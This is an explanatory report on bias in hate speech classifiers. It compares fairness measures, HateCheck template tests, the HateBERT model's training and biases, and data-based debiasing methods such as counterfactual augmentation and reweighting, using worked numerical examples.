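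A counterfactual measure needs no labels, so it can detect bias that a classifier learned from biased annotators. Error rates would hide this bias because they rely on the same labels. But a counterfactual measure ignores accuracy, so a useless classifier that gives every text the same score has a gap of zero. *When to Invoke* (2026) introduces two measures of how consistent a language model's toxicity scores are across groups, and these have a similar limitation. All the test texts are hateful, so a model could get a perfect result by missing every one of them.

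Swapping the group named in a sentence can also change its meaning. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay", a common insult, with "That's so straight", which isn't one. A classifier that scored them equally would be wrong about at least one. The researchers expected such cases to be rarer among harmless comments, so they report the gap separately for harmless and toxic comments and rely mainly on the gap for harmless ones. Single-word swaps also fail on sentences like "Christians go to church", because a sensible Jewish version would have to change both "Christians" and "church".

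The choice of test sentences also affects the size of the gap. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) replaced pronouns with people's names and found that scores moved less in sentences that were already highly toxic, with a correlation of −0.48. The same classifier will therefore tend to show a smaller average gap on a test set with many obviously hateful sentences.

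### A worked example with eight comments

The table shows invented scores for eight comments, made from four sentences that each appear once about Muslims and once about Christians. "Before" and "after" refer to an attempt to reduce the classifier's bias. Both versions of the classifier flag any comment that scores above 0.50.

| Sentence | Label | Before, Muslims | Before, Christians | After, Muslims | After, Christians |
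|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our new neighbours are …" | Harmless | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| "The bakery's owners are …" | Harmless | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| "Nobody should hire …" | Hateful | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "I can't stand …" | Hateful | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Before the change, the classifier flags one of the two harmless comments about Muslims and neither of the two about Christians, a false positive gap of 50 percentage points. Afterwards it flags both harmless comments about Muslims, and the gap is 100 points.

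In this example, Muslims are the group and the comments about Christians are the background. The BPSN AUC compares each harmless comment about Muslims with each hateful comment about Christians, which gives four pairs. Before the change, the hateful comment scores higher in three pairs, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. In the fourth, the harmless comment scores 0.62 and the hateful one 0.55. After the change, the hateful comment scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUC is 1. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are 1 in both versions.

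The counterfactual gap is how far a score moves when the group is swapped. Before the change, the gaps for the four scores are 0.40, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.20, an average of 0.38. Afterwards they are 0.06, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.08, an average of 0.07.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive gap | 50 points | 100 points | Worse |
| Subgroup AUC | 1 | 1 | None |
| BPSN AUC | 0.75 | 1 | Better |
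| BNSP AUC | 1 | 1 | None |
| Counterfactual gap | 0.38 | 0.07 | Better |

The new version scores comments about the two groups much more alike, but the small remaining difference falls right at the threshold. If the company raises the threshold to 0.60, the new version classifies all eight comments correctly, so the false positive gap disappears. No threshold would make the old version classify them all correctly, because it scores one harmless comment about Muslims higher than a hateful comment about Christians. But if the company leaves the threshold at 0.50, its Muslim users are worse off than they were with the old version.

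### Disagreement on real comments

The same thing happens with real comments. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments and applied six debiasing methods, none of which improved every measure for every kind of group. One method trains the classifier on extra copies of the comments in which the group mentioned is swapped for another. For comments about Black and white people, it changed the results as follows.

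| Measure, in percentage points | Ordinary BERT | Trained with swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score when the group is swapped | 3.17 | 0.50 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0.50 | 5.88 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 10.04 | 18.45 |

The method removed most of the bias according to the counterfactual measure but increased it according to the error rates. Swapping the group named in a comment now hardly affects the score, so the identity term itself probably causes little of the remaining gap in error rates. More likely, the comments about the two groups differ in other ways that the classifier handles unequally, or the annotators judged the two sets of comments differently.

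Garg's group had anticipated that the measures could disagree. If two identity terms appear in completely different contexts, a classifier can label every real comment correctly but give a different score when one term is swapped for the other. Even if it scores every swapped pair identically, it may make more mistakes in the contexts where one of the terms usually appears.

Even two measures of the same type can disagree. Czarnowska and colleagues tested several measures on models that classify text as positive or negative. For cisgender people, FNED showed a marked bias and FPED showed none, because the model treated the group differently only in positive sentences. The models weren't hate speech classifiers, but the measures are calculated the same way for both kinds of model.

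Czarnowska and colleagues advise researchers to start from the harm they want to prevent, and to report at least one measure based on decisions and one based on scores. When the harm is false flags on neutral mentions, each group's false positive rate at the platform's own threshold is closest to what users experience. The counterfactual gap on harmless texts is better evidence that the identity term causes the false flags. BPSN is most useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold. If a paper reports only one of these three measures, the other two may have got worse without readers knowing.

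### How HateCheck works

HateCheck, the test suite behind many of the error rates in this report, tests a classifier on one type of sentence at a time, whereas other measures summarise a whole dataset. Röttger and colleagues began with 59 abilities that a hate speech classifier should have, based on earlier research and interviews with staff at 16 British, German and American organisations. They kept the 29 that they could test with short English sentences whose correct label was clear. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

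Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and hate with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which contrasts with "I hate immigrants". The researchers wrote 460 templates and filled them with slurs or the names of seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants), which produced 3,495 sentences. They wrote another 406 sentences individually.

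Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five judging each sentence. For 99.4% of the 3,901 sentences, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.93. Röttger's group removed the 22 disputed sentences and every other sentence from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

Besides the faults described earlier, the tests showed that the systems of 2020 and 2021 coped badly with negation and with praise.

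| | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive statement about a group, flagged | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", flagged | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Abuse of an individual, not as a member of a group, flagged | 72.3% | 44.6% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Hate with spaces between the letters, missed | 56.1% | 62.4% | 26.0% | 77.5% |
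| All sentences, judged correctly | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

Since 68.8% of the sentences are hateful, a program that flagged every sentence would have beaten both BERT models. This weakness was hard to see from their results on tweets held back from their own training sets, where they scored 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight. Those scores were typical of good models at the time.

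The two BERT models had the same architecture but did worst on different groups, which Röttger and colleagues take as a sign that the training data matter. The suite can't confirm this because it records only a classifier's decisions, not the reasons for them. The error rates also depend on the single threshold used for each system, which was a score of 50% for Perspective.

### What template tests cannot show

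Röttger's group warns that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, not that it works well in general. Template sentences are also shorter and clearer than many real comments. When Borkan's group tested Perspective's toxicity model on both, the real comments revealed more bias. On the templates, the BPSN AUC for "black" was 0.99 in the first version of the model and 1.0 in the later one, which suggests little bias. On the Civil Comments data, however, comments mentioning Black people were among those the model was most biased towards scoring as toxic. The model also did badly on real comments about the groups it handled worst in the templates, so the templates detected severe bias but missed milder cases.

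Template tests also contain fewer distinct phrasings than test cases. HateCheck's 126 neutral statements about groups are 18 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. If a classifier misclassifies one of those sentences for every group, its error rate on that test rises by 5.6 percentage points.

Jin and colleagues, who call HateCheck's examples simplistic, compared it with GPT-HateCheck, a suite that tests most of the same abilities with more varied sentences written by GPT-3.5. On GPT-HateCheck, Perspective caught 62% of the hateful sentences about women, 55% of those about disabled people, and at least 95% of those about gay people, Black people and Muslims. The researchers then corrected each score for the bias they had measured for that group on the HateCheck templates. The share caught rose to 78% for women and 75% for disabled people, and few of the additional flags were wrong. The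 bias measured on templates therefore carried over to new sentences, although a language model wrote them. The correction did little for ToxDect-roberta or for two versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, because their scores cluster near 0 and 1.

Tests that swap one identity term for another miss some faults, including dialect bias, because changing "Muslims" to "women" does not change the dialect. HateCheck also presents each sentence without the surrounding conversation or the speaker's identity, which people often need to judge whether a slur is being reclaimed.

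The mix of sentences can also distort comparisons between groups. This happened with HateCheck, which includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Wang and Song count 553 templates that concern a group, but only 421 of them appear for all seven groups. Of the other 132, 81 test reclaimed slurs and 30 test words that can be slurs but also have an innocent meaning.

To remove the effect of this uneven mix, Wang and Song compare groups only within the same template. A group's excess error is:

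Δ_g = average over templates of (error for group g − average error for the other six groups)

Excess error compares a classifier's errors for one group with its errors for other groups in the same sentences, counting each error as 1 and each correct decision as 0. A positive value on harmless templates means that the classifier wrongly flags that group more often than the others. In a 2026 audit, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people, but its excess error for the group was only 3.6 percentage points.

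*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten other languages, drops both kinds of slur test because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. This makes comparisons between groups more even, but the multilingual suite can't detect wrongful flagging of reclaimed slurs, which harms only the groups that use them.

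## What is HateBERT, and how biased is it?

HateBERT is a version of BERT that Caselli and colleagues trained further on almost 1.5 million messages from banned Reddit communities. They wanted to make abuse detection more accurate, not fairer. Classifiers built on HateBERT are biased by which group a sentence mentions and which dialect it uses. Classifiers built on plain BERT have these biases too, and the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

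### Retraining on banned communities

BERT was trained on English books and Wikipedia, which contain little online abuse. Caselli's group filled that gap with messages from Reddit, a discussion site made up of user-created and user-moderated communities. The group listed communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content and extracted their messages from a public archive. The resulting corpus, RAL-E, contains 1,492,740 messages from January 2012 to June 2015.

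They then continued BERT's original gap-filling training on about 1.48 million of these messages. The messages contain 43 million tokens, roughly 1% as much text as BERT first learned from. The network went through them 100 times, which took 18 days on one graphics processor.

HateBERT kept BERT's vocabulary, so the two models split a text into the same tokens and differ only in their weights. To check that the weights had shifted towards abuse, Caselli's group had both models complete short sentences such as "Women are …". BERT's three most likely words were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", with a combined probability of 13%. HateBERT's were three insults to women's intelligence, with a combined probability of 39%.

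The researchers also tried "men", "you", "he" and "she". HateBERT consistently predicted insults or swear words, while BERT very rarely did. The test therefore shows that HateBERT predicts abuse about almost anyone. It can't show whether HateBERT predicts more abuse about some groups than others, because none of the five sentences mentions a religion, an ethnic group or a sexual orientation.

Caselli's group introduced this slant deliberately, because earlier work had suggested that word vectors learned from hostile text can help a classifier recognise hostility. They call HateBERT "intrinsically biased" and ask researchers to bear this in mind before using it in the real world.

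The researchers also acknowledge that one community dominates the corpus. About 98% of the messages come from r/fatpeoplehate, whose members mocked fat people. "Disgusting", "lazy" and "ham" are among the ten most frequent words they counted as offensive. Most of the other 28 communities have racist names, but those whose names single out Black people supplied only about 1,200 messages, less than 0.1% of the total. One community named for violence against gay men supplied three messages, and no community's name refers to Muslims. Members of r/fatpeoplehate may have insulted these groups too, but HateBERT mostly learned from abuse about weight.

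In 2021 the researchers were extending the model with another 1.3 million messages, collected mainly to correct this imbalance. The public download page, *GroNLP/hateBERT* by Caselli, Basile and colleagues, still describes a model trained on "more than 1 million posts" and refers readers to the 2021 paper.

### How much accuracy did it gain?

HateBERT only predicts missing words in text, so it needs fine-tuning on labelled posts before it can work as a classifier. Caselli's group fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT in the same way on three datasets. OffensEval and AbusEval contain the same 14,100 tweets, mentioned earlier, labelled for offence in OffensEval and for abuse in AbusEval. HatEval contains 13,000 tweets labelled for hate against women or migrants. The table gives macro F1 out of 100. The first three rows are averages over five training runs, and the others come from the best run.

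| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | OffensEval | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| AbusEval | AbusEval | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| HatEval | HatEval | 48.0 | 51.6 |
| OffensEval | AbusEval | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| OffensEval | HatEval | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| AbusEval | OffensEval | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| HatEval | OffensEval | 57.2 | 54.3 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | 59.0 | 55.5 |

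HateBERT did better on all three datasets when it was fine-tuned and tested on tweets from the same dataset. The gain on OffensEval was no larger than the usual variation between runs, but the other two gains were several times larger than that. HateBERT improved most on AbusEval, possibly in part because it was trained heavily on r/fatpeoplehate and AbusEval's definition of abuse includes attacks on a person's appearance.

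When trained on one dataset and tested on another, HateBERT matched or beat BERT if the training labels were for offence or abuse. After training on HatEval, it did worse than BERT on both other datasets. It found 18% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval, compared with 22% for BERT, and a smaller share of its flags were correct. Caselli's group expected transfer to work best from a broad label to a narrower one, since a model trained only on hate against women and migrants has not learned to recognise other offensive language.

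The low HatEval scores show how the models treat posts about two of the groups they are meant to protect. Macro F1 averages the F1 for hateful tweets and the F1 for all others. HateBERT's macro F1 was 51.6 and its F1 for hateful tweets was 64.5, so its F1 for the others was about 38.7. The test set has 1,252 hateful tweets and 1,748 others. With those counts, the scores are only possible if HateBERT caught about 98% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 76% of the others. By the same calculation, BERT wrongly flagged about 80% of the non-hateful tweets.

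A false positive rate of 76% is hard to reconcile with Caselli and colleagues' claim that classifiers built on HateBERT don't flag too many posts. Some of the wrongly flagged tweets may well be offensive in other ways, since HatEval counts abuse of other targets as non-hateful. The training data probably also contribute to the errors, because HateBERT scored much higher on HatEval's test tweets after training on AbusEval (62.4) than after training on HatEval itself (51.6).

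Later work casts doubt on the size of HateBERT's advantage. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared several base models on seven datasets. When they trained one layer of each model at a time and kept the best result, HateBERT beat BERT on five datasets, by at most 1.4 points. BERTweet, a similar model trained on 850 million ordinary tweets, beat HateBERT on six of the seven.

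In another experiment, Masud and colleagues froze the base models and trained only the part that turns their output into a decision. HateBERT tended to do poorly when that part had a single layer. With two layers, plain BERT matched or, in several cases, beat the specialised models. The researchers advise anyone who uses HateBERT to report results for BERTweet as well. Most of the seven datasets consist of tweets, so BERTweet may have benefited simply from having been trained on tweets.

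Researchers still use HateBERT, partly because it is small and free. In June 2026 its download page showed 8,140 downloads over the previous month. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability with Context-Bounded Semi-hard Negative Mining* (2026) fine-tunes both BERT and HateBERT to detect hate that contains no explicit insult, using a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. But researchers no longer always compare new detectors with HateBERT. *PersonaHate* (November 2026) tests its detectors against 14 others, most of them large language models, but not against HateBERT.

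### Which groups does it score higher?

Jin and colleagues' experiment with HateCheck templates gives the most direct evidence of identity-term bias in HateBERT. They tested the version that Caselli's group had fine-tuned on OffensEval. Because one slur can be more hateful than another, they left out templates with slurs. The seven versions of each sentence therefore differ only in a neutral group name.

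Like the other models, HateBERT on average scored sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims above the median for their template, and sentences about women and disabled people below it. The larger of the two Llama Guard 3 models in the experiment was less biased than the smaller one.

Measuring from the median misses any bias that all seven groups share. If a model added 20 points to every sentence that named any of the groups, each group would sit at the median and the measured bias would be zero. The method can show that HateBERT scores "Muslims" higher for hate than "women", but not whether it treats either word neutrally.

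Perspective, ToxDect-roberta and Llama Guard lean the same way as HateBERT without having been retrained on RAL-E, which is a reason to doubt that RAL-E is the main cause of HateBERT's bias. RAL-E also contains very little text from communities devoted to hating the three groups with raised scores. A more likely cause is something the models have in common, such as labelled data in which hate against some groups is much more frequent than hate against others. The retraining could still have made the bias larger or smaller. Finding out would require comparing HateBERT with a plain BERT fine-tuned on the same tweets, which Jin's group did not test.

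Jin and colleagues found a second weakness related to tone. They used GPT-4o to label the main emotion that each sentence in GPT-HateCheck expresses towards the group it mentions. The table shows how often each model wrongly flagged harmless sentences.

| | Negative emotion | Positive emotion |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 68% | 9% |
| ToxDect-roberta | 52% | 15% |
| Perspective | 17% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller | 15% | 6% |
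| Llama Guard 3, larger | 6% | 2% |

The harmless sentences with negative emotions include people objecting to hate or expressing sadness about it. HateBERT flagged two thirds of these sentences, so a platform that relied on it would silence many people who speak up for a targeted group. This is partly due to the label mismatch described earlier, because the version Jin's group tested was trained to detect offence, not hate. The large gap between HateBERT and Perspective is weak evidence about their base models, since the two also differ in training data and labels.

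### Correcting scores by subtraction

Once a model's bias towards each group is known, a developer can subtract it from the score. If s is the original score and b is the bias towards the group that the text names, then:

corrected score = s − b

Jin and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Muslims that scores 0.65 on a model with a bias of 0.13 towards Muslims. The corrected score is 0.65 − 0.13 = 0.52, so the model still flags the sentence at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the sentence had originally scored 0.60, its corrected score would be 0.47 and the model would not flag it. Subtracting 0.13 from the score has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.63 for texts about Muslims. For a group with a negative bias, the correction has the effect of lowering the threshold.

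The table shows what the correction did to HateBERT's results on GPT-HateCheck.

| | Hateful sentences caught, before | After | Flags that were correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 59% | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| Disabled people | 61% | 73% | 82% | 82% |
| Immigrants | 76% | 73% | 86% | 86% |
| Trans people | 78% | 82% | 86% | 85% |
| Muslims | 85% | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| Black people | 86% | 79% | 79% | 81% |
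| Gay people | 87% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 76% | 77% | 83% | 83% |

The correction narrowed the gap in the share of hate caught between the best- and worst-protected groups from 28 percentage points to 21. The share caught rose most for disabled people, and the share of flags that were correct did not fall for them. But the correction catches more hate against some groups by catching less against others, and HateBERT now misses 21% of the hateful sentences about Black people, up from 14%.

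In return, it should wrongly flag fewer harmless sentences about Black people. Jin and colleagues don't report false positive rates by group, but the change can be roughly estimated. GPT-HateCheck has 741 sentences about Black people, and about two thirds of the whole suite is hateful. If the same is true of these 741, the corrected model wrongly flagged about 20 fewer harmless sentences and missed about 35 more hateful ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed attack.

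The correction did little for ToxDect-roberta, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1. If it gives a harmless sentence about Black people a score of 0.99, subtracting its bias of 0.339 leaves 0.651, which is still well above the threshold. That bias is an average across templates. About a third of the templates' scores jump from near 0 to near 1 when the group changes, while the rest hardly move, so subtracting the same number from all of them can't correct both kinds. HateBERT's scores are spread more evenly, so many are close enough to the threshold for a small correction to change whether a sentence is flagged.

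The method also requires knowing which group a post is about. GPT-HateCheck labels the group in every sentence, but a platform would need a word list or another classifier, and would have to decide how to handle posts that name two groups. Jin and colleagues call the method naive and do not claim that it is effective or new. It is easy to try because it needs no retraining, and their results suggest that developers should first check how the model's scores are distributed.

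### Is HateBERT less fair than plain BERT?

The most direct comparison concerns dialect. In *AAEBERT*, Okpala, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT on eight Twitter datasets. They then ran each classifier on 999 tweets in African American English and 999 in white-aligned English, drawn from the collection by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. For each label, they divided the average probability for the African American English tweets by the average for the white-aligned tweets. A ratio of 2 means the label's average probability was twice as high for African American English. The table shows half of the 14 labels.

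| Training data and label | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 tweets, "hate" | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 2017 tweets, "offensive" | 2.57 | 2.65 |
| 2018 tweets, "hate" | 2.14 | 2.47 |
| 2018 tweets, "abuse" | 2.06 | 2.05 |
| HatEval, "hate" | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| OffensEval, "offensive" | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| 2016 tweets labelled partly by activists, "sexism" | 6.76 | 3.65 |

Across all 14 labels, HateBERT had the lower ratio for ten and BERT for four. This is weak evidence that training on hateful text reduces dialect bias. If the two models were equally biased and chance decided which had the lower ratio on each label, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The labels also aren't independent, because several come from the same dataset and therefore the same classifier. On the three labels for hate itself, HateBERT had the lower ratio for one and BERT for two.

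Some of the ratios are also fragile. For the label "racism" in one dataset, BERT's ratio was 0.97 and HateBERT's 1.20, but the average probabilities behind them were all 0.3% or 0.4%. Like the flag rates that Davidson's group reported, the ratios come from unlabelled tweets, so they are not error rates.

The ratio depended more on the training data than on the choice of model. With HateBERT as the base model, it ranged from 1.08 to 3.71 depending on the dataset and label. For most labels, switching from BERT to HateBERT changed the ratio by less than 0.35.

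Okpala and colleagues also tried to remove the bias with adversarial training, in which a second network predicts a tweet's dialect and the classifier is trained to make that prediction harder. This lowered all 14 of HateBERT's ratios. For "offensive" in the 2017 tweets, the ratio fell from 2.65 to 1.56, but only because the average probability for white-aligned English rose proportionally more (from 14% to 34%) than the probability for African American English (from 37% to 53%). The probability for African American English rose for nine of the 14 labels, so at a fixed threshold the classifier could flag many of its speakers more often than before.

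*Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including HateBERT, against the judgements of annotators of different genders and ethnicities. Most of the models were less certain about labels from non-white annotators than about labels from white ones. But the study ran each model in its default setup, and the version of HateBERT on the public download page has no trained classification layer. If the study used that version, HateBERT's decisions were close to random, which would explain its F1 scores of about 0.5 on both datasets. In that case, we could learn little about RAL-E from its fairness results.

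Small differences between single models may also be noise. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) tested more than a dozen base models on two toxicity tasks and found that fairness can vary more than accuracy when only the random starting weights change. Okpala's group doesn't report repeated runs. A gap as small as 1.65 against 1.69 could easily reverse if they trained the same classifiers again.

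A fair test would involve fine-tuning BERT and HateBERT many times on the same posts and comparing their errors on sentences that differ only in the group named. Even that would not show that hateful content caused a difference, because retraining on RAL-E exposed BERT to both abuse and the informal English of social media, which Wikipedia lacks. Separating the two effects would require a third model, retrained on the same amount of ordinary Reddit conversation.

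Until someone runs such a test, a developer worried about bias has more reason to check the labelled posts used for fine-tuning than the base model. In *Thesis Distillation* (2023), Elsafoury compared several sources of bias in hate speech classifiers and found that bias in the fine-tuning data affected fairness more than bias in the pre-trained model did. Elsafoury also found that measured fairness depends heavily on the test dataset.

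## Does changing the training data remove the bias?

Changing the training data can narrow the gaps between groups, but no method has closed them. Developers can add harmless posts about a group, add copies of posts that name a different group, give some posts more weight, drop posts or correct labels. The largest improvements were measured on template sentences, using networks that predate BERT, and improvements on real tweets are smaller. Adversarial training keeps the posts and is meant to hide the group or dialect from the classifier, but how well it works also depends on the make-up of the training set.

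### Adding harmless text

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce bias in a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it |
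|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% |

One method adds harmless texts containing each over-represented term until the proportion of texts with that term that are toxic matches the proportion in the whole dataset. This can take a lot of text. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports that 57.4% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. About 640 training comments contain "gay", of which about 370 are toxic. Lowering the toxic share of these comments to 9.6% would require about 3,200 more harmless texts containing the word.

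Harmless comments of this kind were too rare to collect cheaply, so Dixon's group took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. They labelled 1,000 of them, and 99.5% were harmless. They also matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network could otherwise have learned that long texts are harmless. They added 4,620 passages in all, and trained another classifier with the same number of randomly chosen passages as a control.

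| | Original data | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive gaps, summed over terms | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative gaps, summed over terms | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The false positive gaps shrank by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The random passages used as a control didn't help, so the choice of passages made the difference. The sums are hard to interpret, because 51 gaps of at most 1 each can't add up to 74. Zhang and colleagues give the same results as 7.413 and 5.294, so Dixon's group probably added up its ten training runs instead of averaging them. By Zhang's figures, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

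Language models can now write the missing text. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a set of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements that GPT-3 generated in balanced numbers for each group. Classifiers fine-tuned on this set got much better at detecting implicit toxicity. *PersonaHate* used eight language models and 2,285 fictional speakers to generate training data about 34 groups. Small detectors trained on this data performed almost as well as prompted commercial models on other datasets. Both results concern accuracy, which can improve while the gaps between groups stay the same.

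### Swapping the group in existing posts

Counterfactual data augmentation means training on copies of existing posts with the group swapped, as Wang and colleagues did on Civil Comments. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, did this with about 18,000 of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had gathered. A classifier trained on the original tweets classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. Park's group swapped male and female words and kept each tweet's label.

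They also tried two other changes. One replaced the network's word vectors with a version from which earlier researchers had removed gender stereotypes. The other trained the network first on the near-random 2018 tweets, which showed much less gender bias, and then on the sexism data. The table gives the results for a GRU, a type of network that reads a text word by word, on 1,152 template sentences.

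| | False positive gap | False negative gap | AUC on templates | AUC on ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25.4 points | 30.1 points | 0.633 | 0.887 |
| Debiased word vectors | 27.0 | 27.4 | 0.658 | 0.882 |
| Swapped copies | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.657 | 0.879 |
| Swapped copies and debiased vectors | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| Training on the 2018 tweets first | 18.1 | 24.1 | 0.761 | 0.874 |
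| All three | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Swapping accounted for most of the reduction in bias. Combined with debiased vectors, it cut the gaps by 89% and 98%, the best result in the study. This classifier treated men and women almost equally, but its AUC was 0.667, which means it ranked an abusive template sentence above a harmless one only two times out of three. The version with all three changes had somewhat larger gaps but was far better at recognising abuse in the templates. Swapping was less effective on a convolutional network, where it reduced the false positive gap only from 26.3 to 10.4 points.

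Swapping makes two terms equally strong signs of hate, but it doesn't necessarily make them neutral. In the earlier example, "Muslim" appears in 200 of the 5,000 hateful training posts and 75 of the 15,000 others. Suppose that "Christian" appears in 20 of the hateful posts and 60 of the others, and that no post contains both words.

| | Likelihood ratio before swapping | After swapping |
|---|---|---|
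| "Muslim" | 8 | 4.7 |
| "Christian" | 1 | 4.7 |

After swapping, the words for Muslims and Christians each appear in 220 hateful posts and 135 others. Training on this data should make the classifier less likely to flag harmless posts about Muslims but more likely to flag harmless posts about Christians. A measure that compares the two groups would show no bias.

Zhang and colleagues object that swapping can produce nonsense such as "He gives birth", and that it becomes impractical with many groups. With 50 groups, every post that names one would need 49 copies. The right list of groups also varies by country. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies the method to Dutch posts. It starts from an English list but describes some of the groups on it, such as Sikhs, as irrelevant to hate speech in the Netherlands.

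### Giving posts different weights

Zhang's group avoids creating text by changing how much each existing post counts in training. The weight of a post is:

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Here y is the post's label and z is the set of identity terms it contains. P(y | z) is the label's share of posts with those terms, and Q(y) is what its share would be in an unbiased dataset. The researchers set Q(y) to the label's share of the whole dataset. If we ignore any other identity terms, the weights for the 868 Wikipedia comments that contain "gay" are as follows.

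| | Comments | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 498 | 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17 | 83 |
| Harmless | 370 | 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12 | 785 |

The weighted totals still add up to 868, but only 9.6% of that is toxic, the same share as in the whole dataset, so the word "gay" on its own no longer predicts the label.

Zhang and colleagues prove that training on the weighted posts is equivalent, on average, to training on an unbiased dataset. They define "unbiased" to mean that the label doesn't depend on the group, which is a choice about what the classifier should learn, since some groups may really attract more abuse. They also assume that, among posts with the same label and identity terms, the rest of the text doesn't affect whether a post got into the dataset. A keyword search for slurs violates this assumption because it misses hateful posts that don't contain them, and weighting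 can't restore those posts.

The next table compares weighting with the other two methods on template sentences. Zhang's group used a convolutional network for the Wikipedia comments and an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, for the other datasets.

| Training data | Method | False positive gaps, summed | False negative gaps, summed | AUC on ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism tweets | None | 0.147 | 0.204 | 0.920 |
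| | Swapped copies | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.911 |
| | Weights | 0.057 | 0.086 | 0.897 |
| Wikipedia comments | None | 7.413 | 3.673 | 0.960 |
| | Added harmless text | 5.294 | 3.073 | 0.959 |
| | Weights | 4.798 | 2.491 | 0.956 |
| Civil Comments | None | 3.088 | 3.317 | 0.928 |
| | Added harmless text | 0.180 | 3.111 | 0.928 |
| | Weights | 0.085 | 2.538 | 0.922 |

Weighting did about as well as adding text but lowered accuracy slightly more. On Civil Comments the false positive gaps almost vanished, but the weighted classifier flagged only 0.1% of harmless template sentences, so the gaps could hardly have been large. Borkan's tests of Perspective showed that a classifier can look unbiased on such sentences and still be biased on real comments. The false negative gaps on Civil Comments did not shrink by a statistically significant amount.

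*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) applied a similar reweighting to BERT in order to reduce dialect bias.

### Filtering posts and correcting labels

All these methods take the labels as given, yet annotators often mislabel harmless tweets in African American English. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tested whether debiasing can work with flawed labels or whether correcting the labels is better. They fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on the near-random 2018 tweets, leaving out spam and merging "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic label, for a total of 32,000 toxic tweets and 54,000 others.

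Their first method, an ensemble called Learned-Mixin, trains two models together. A simple model sees only the suspect feature, such as how many listed swear words a tweet contains, while RoBERTa sees the whole tweet. Training combines their predictions:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + g · log b)

Here p is RoBERTa's prediction, b is the simple model's, and g is a number that sets how much weight the simple model gets for each tweet. If swear words alone are enough to predict a tweet's label, the combined prediction is already right and RoBERTa learns little from that tweet. It learns more from tweets in which the swear words are misleading. After training, the researchers discard the simple model.

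The ensemble method works only if the suspect feature predicts toxicity well. A simple model given only neutral identity terms classified 63% of tweets correctly, no better than labeling every tweet harmless. Zhou's group therefore couldn't use the method on those terms alone and combined them with slurs and swear words.

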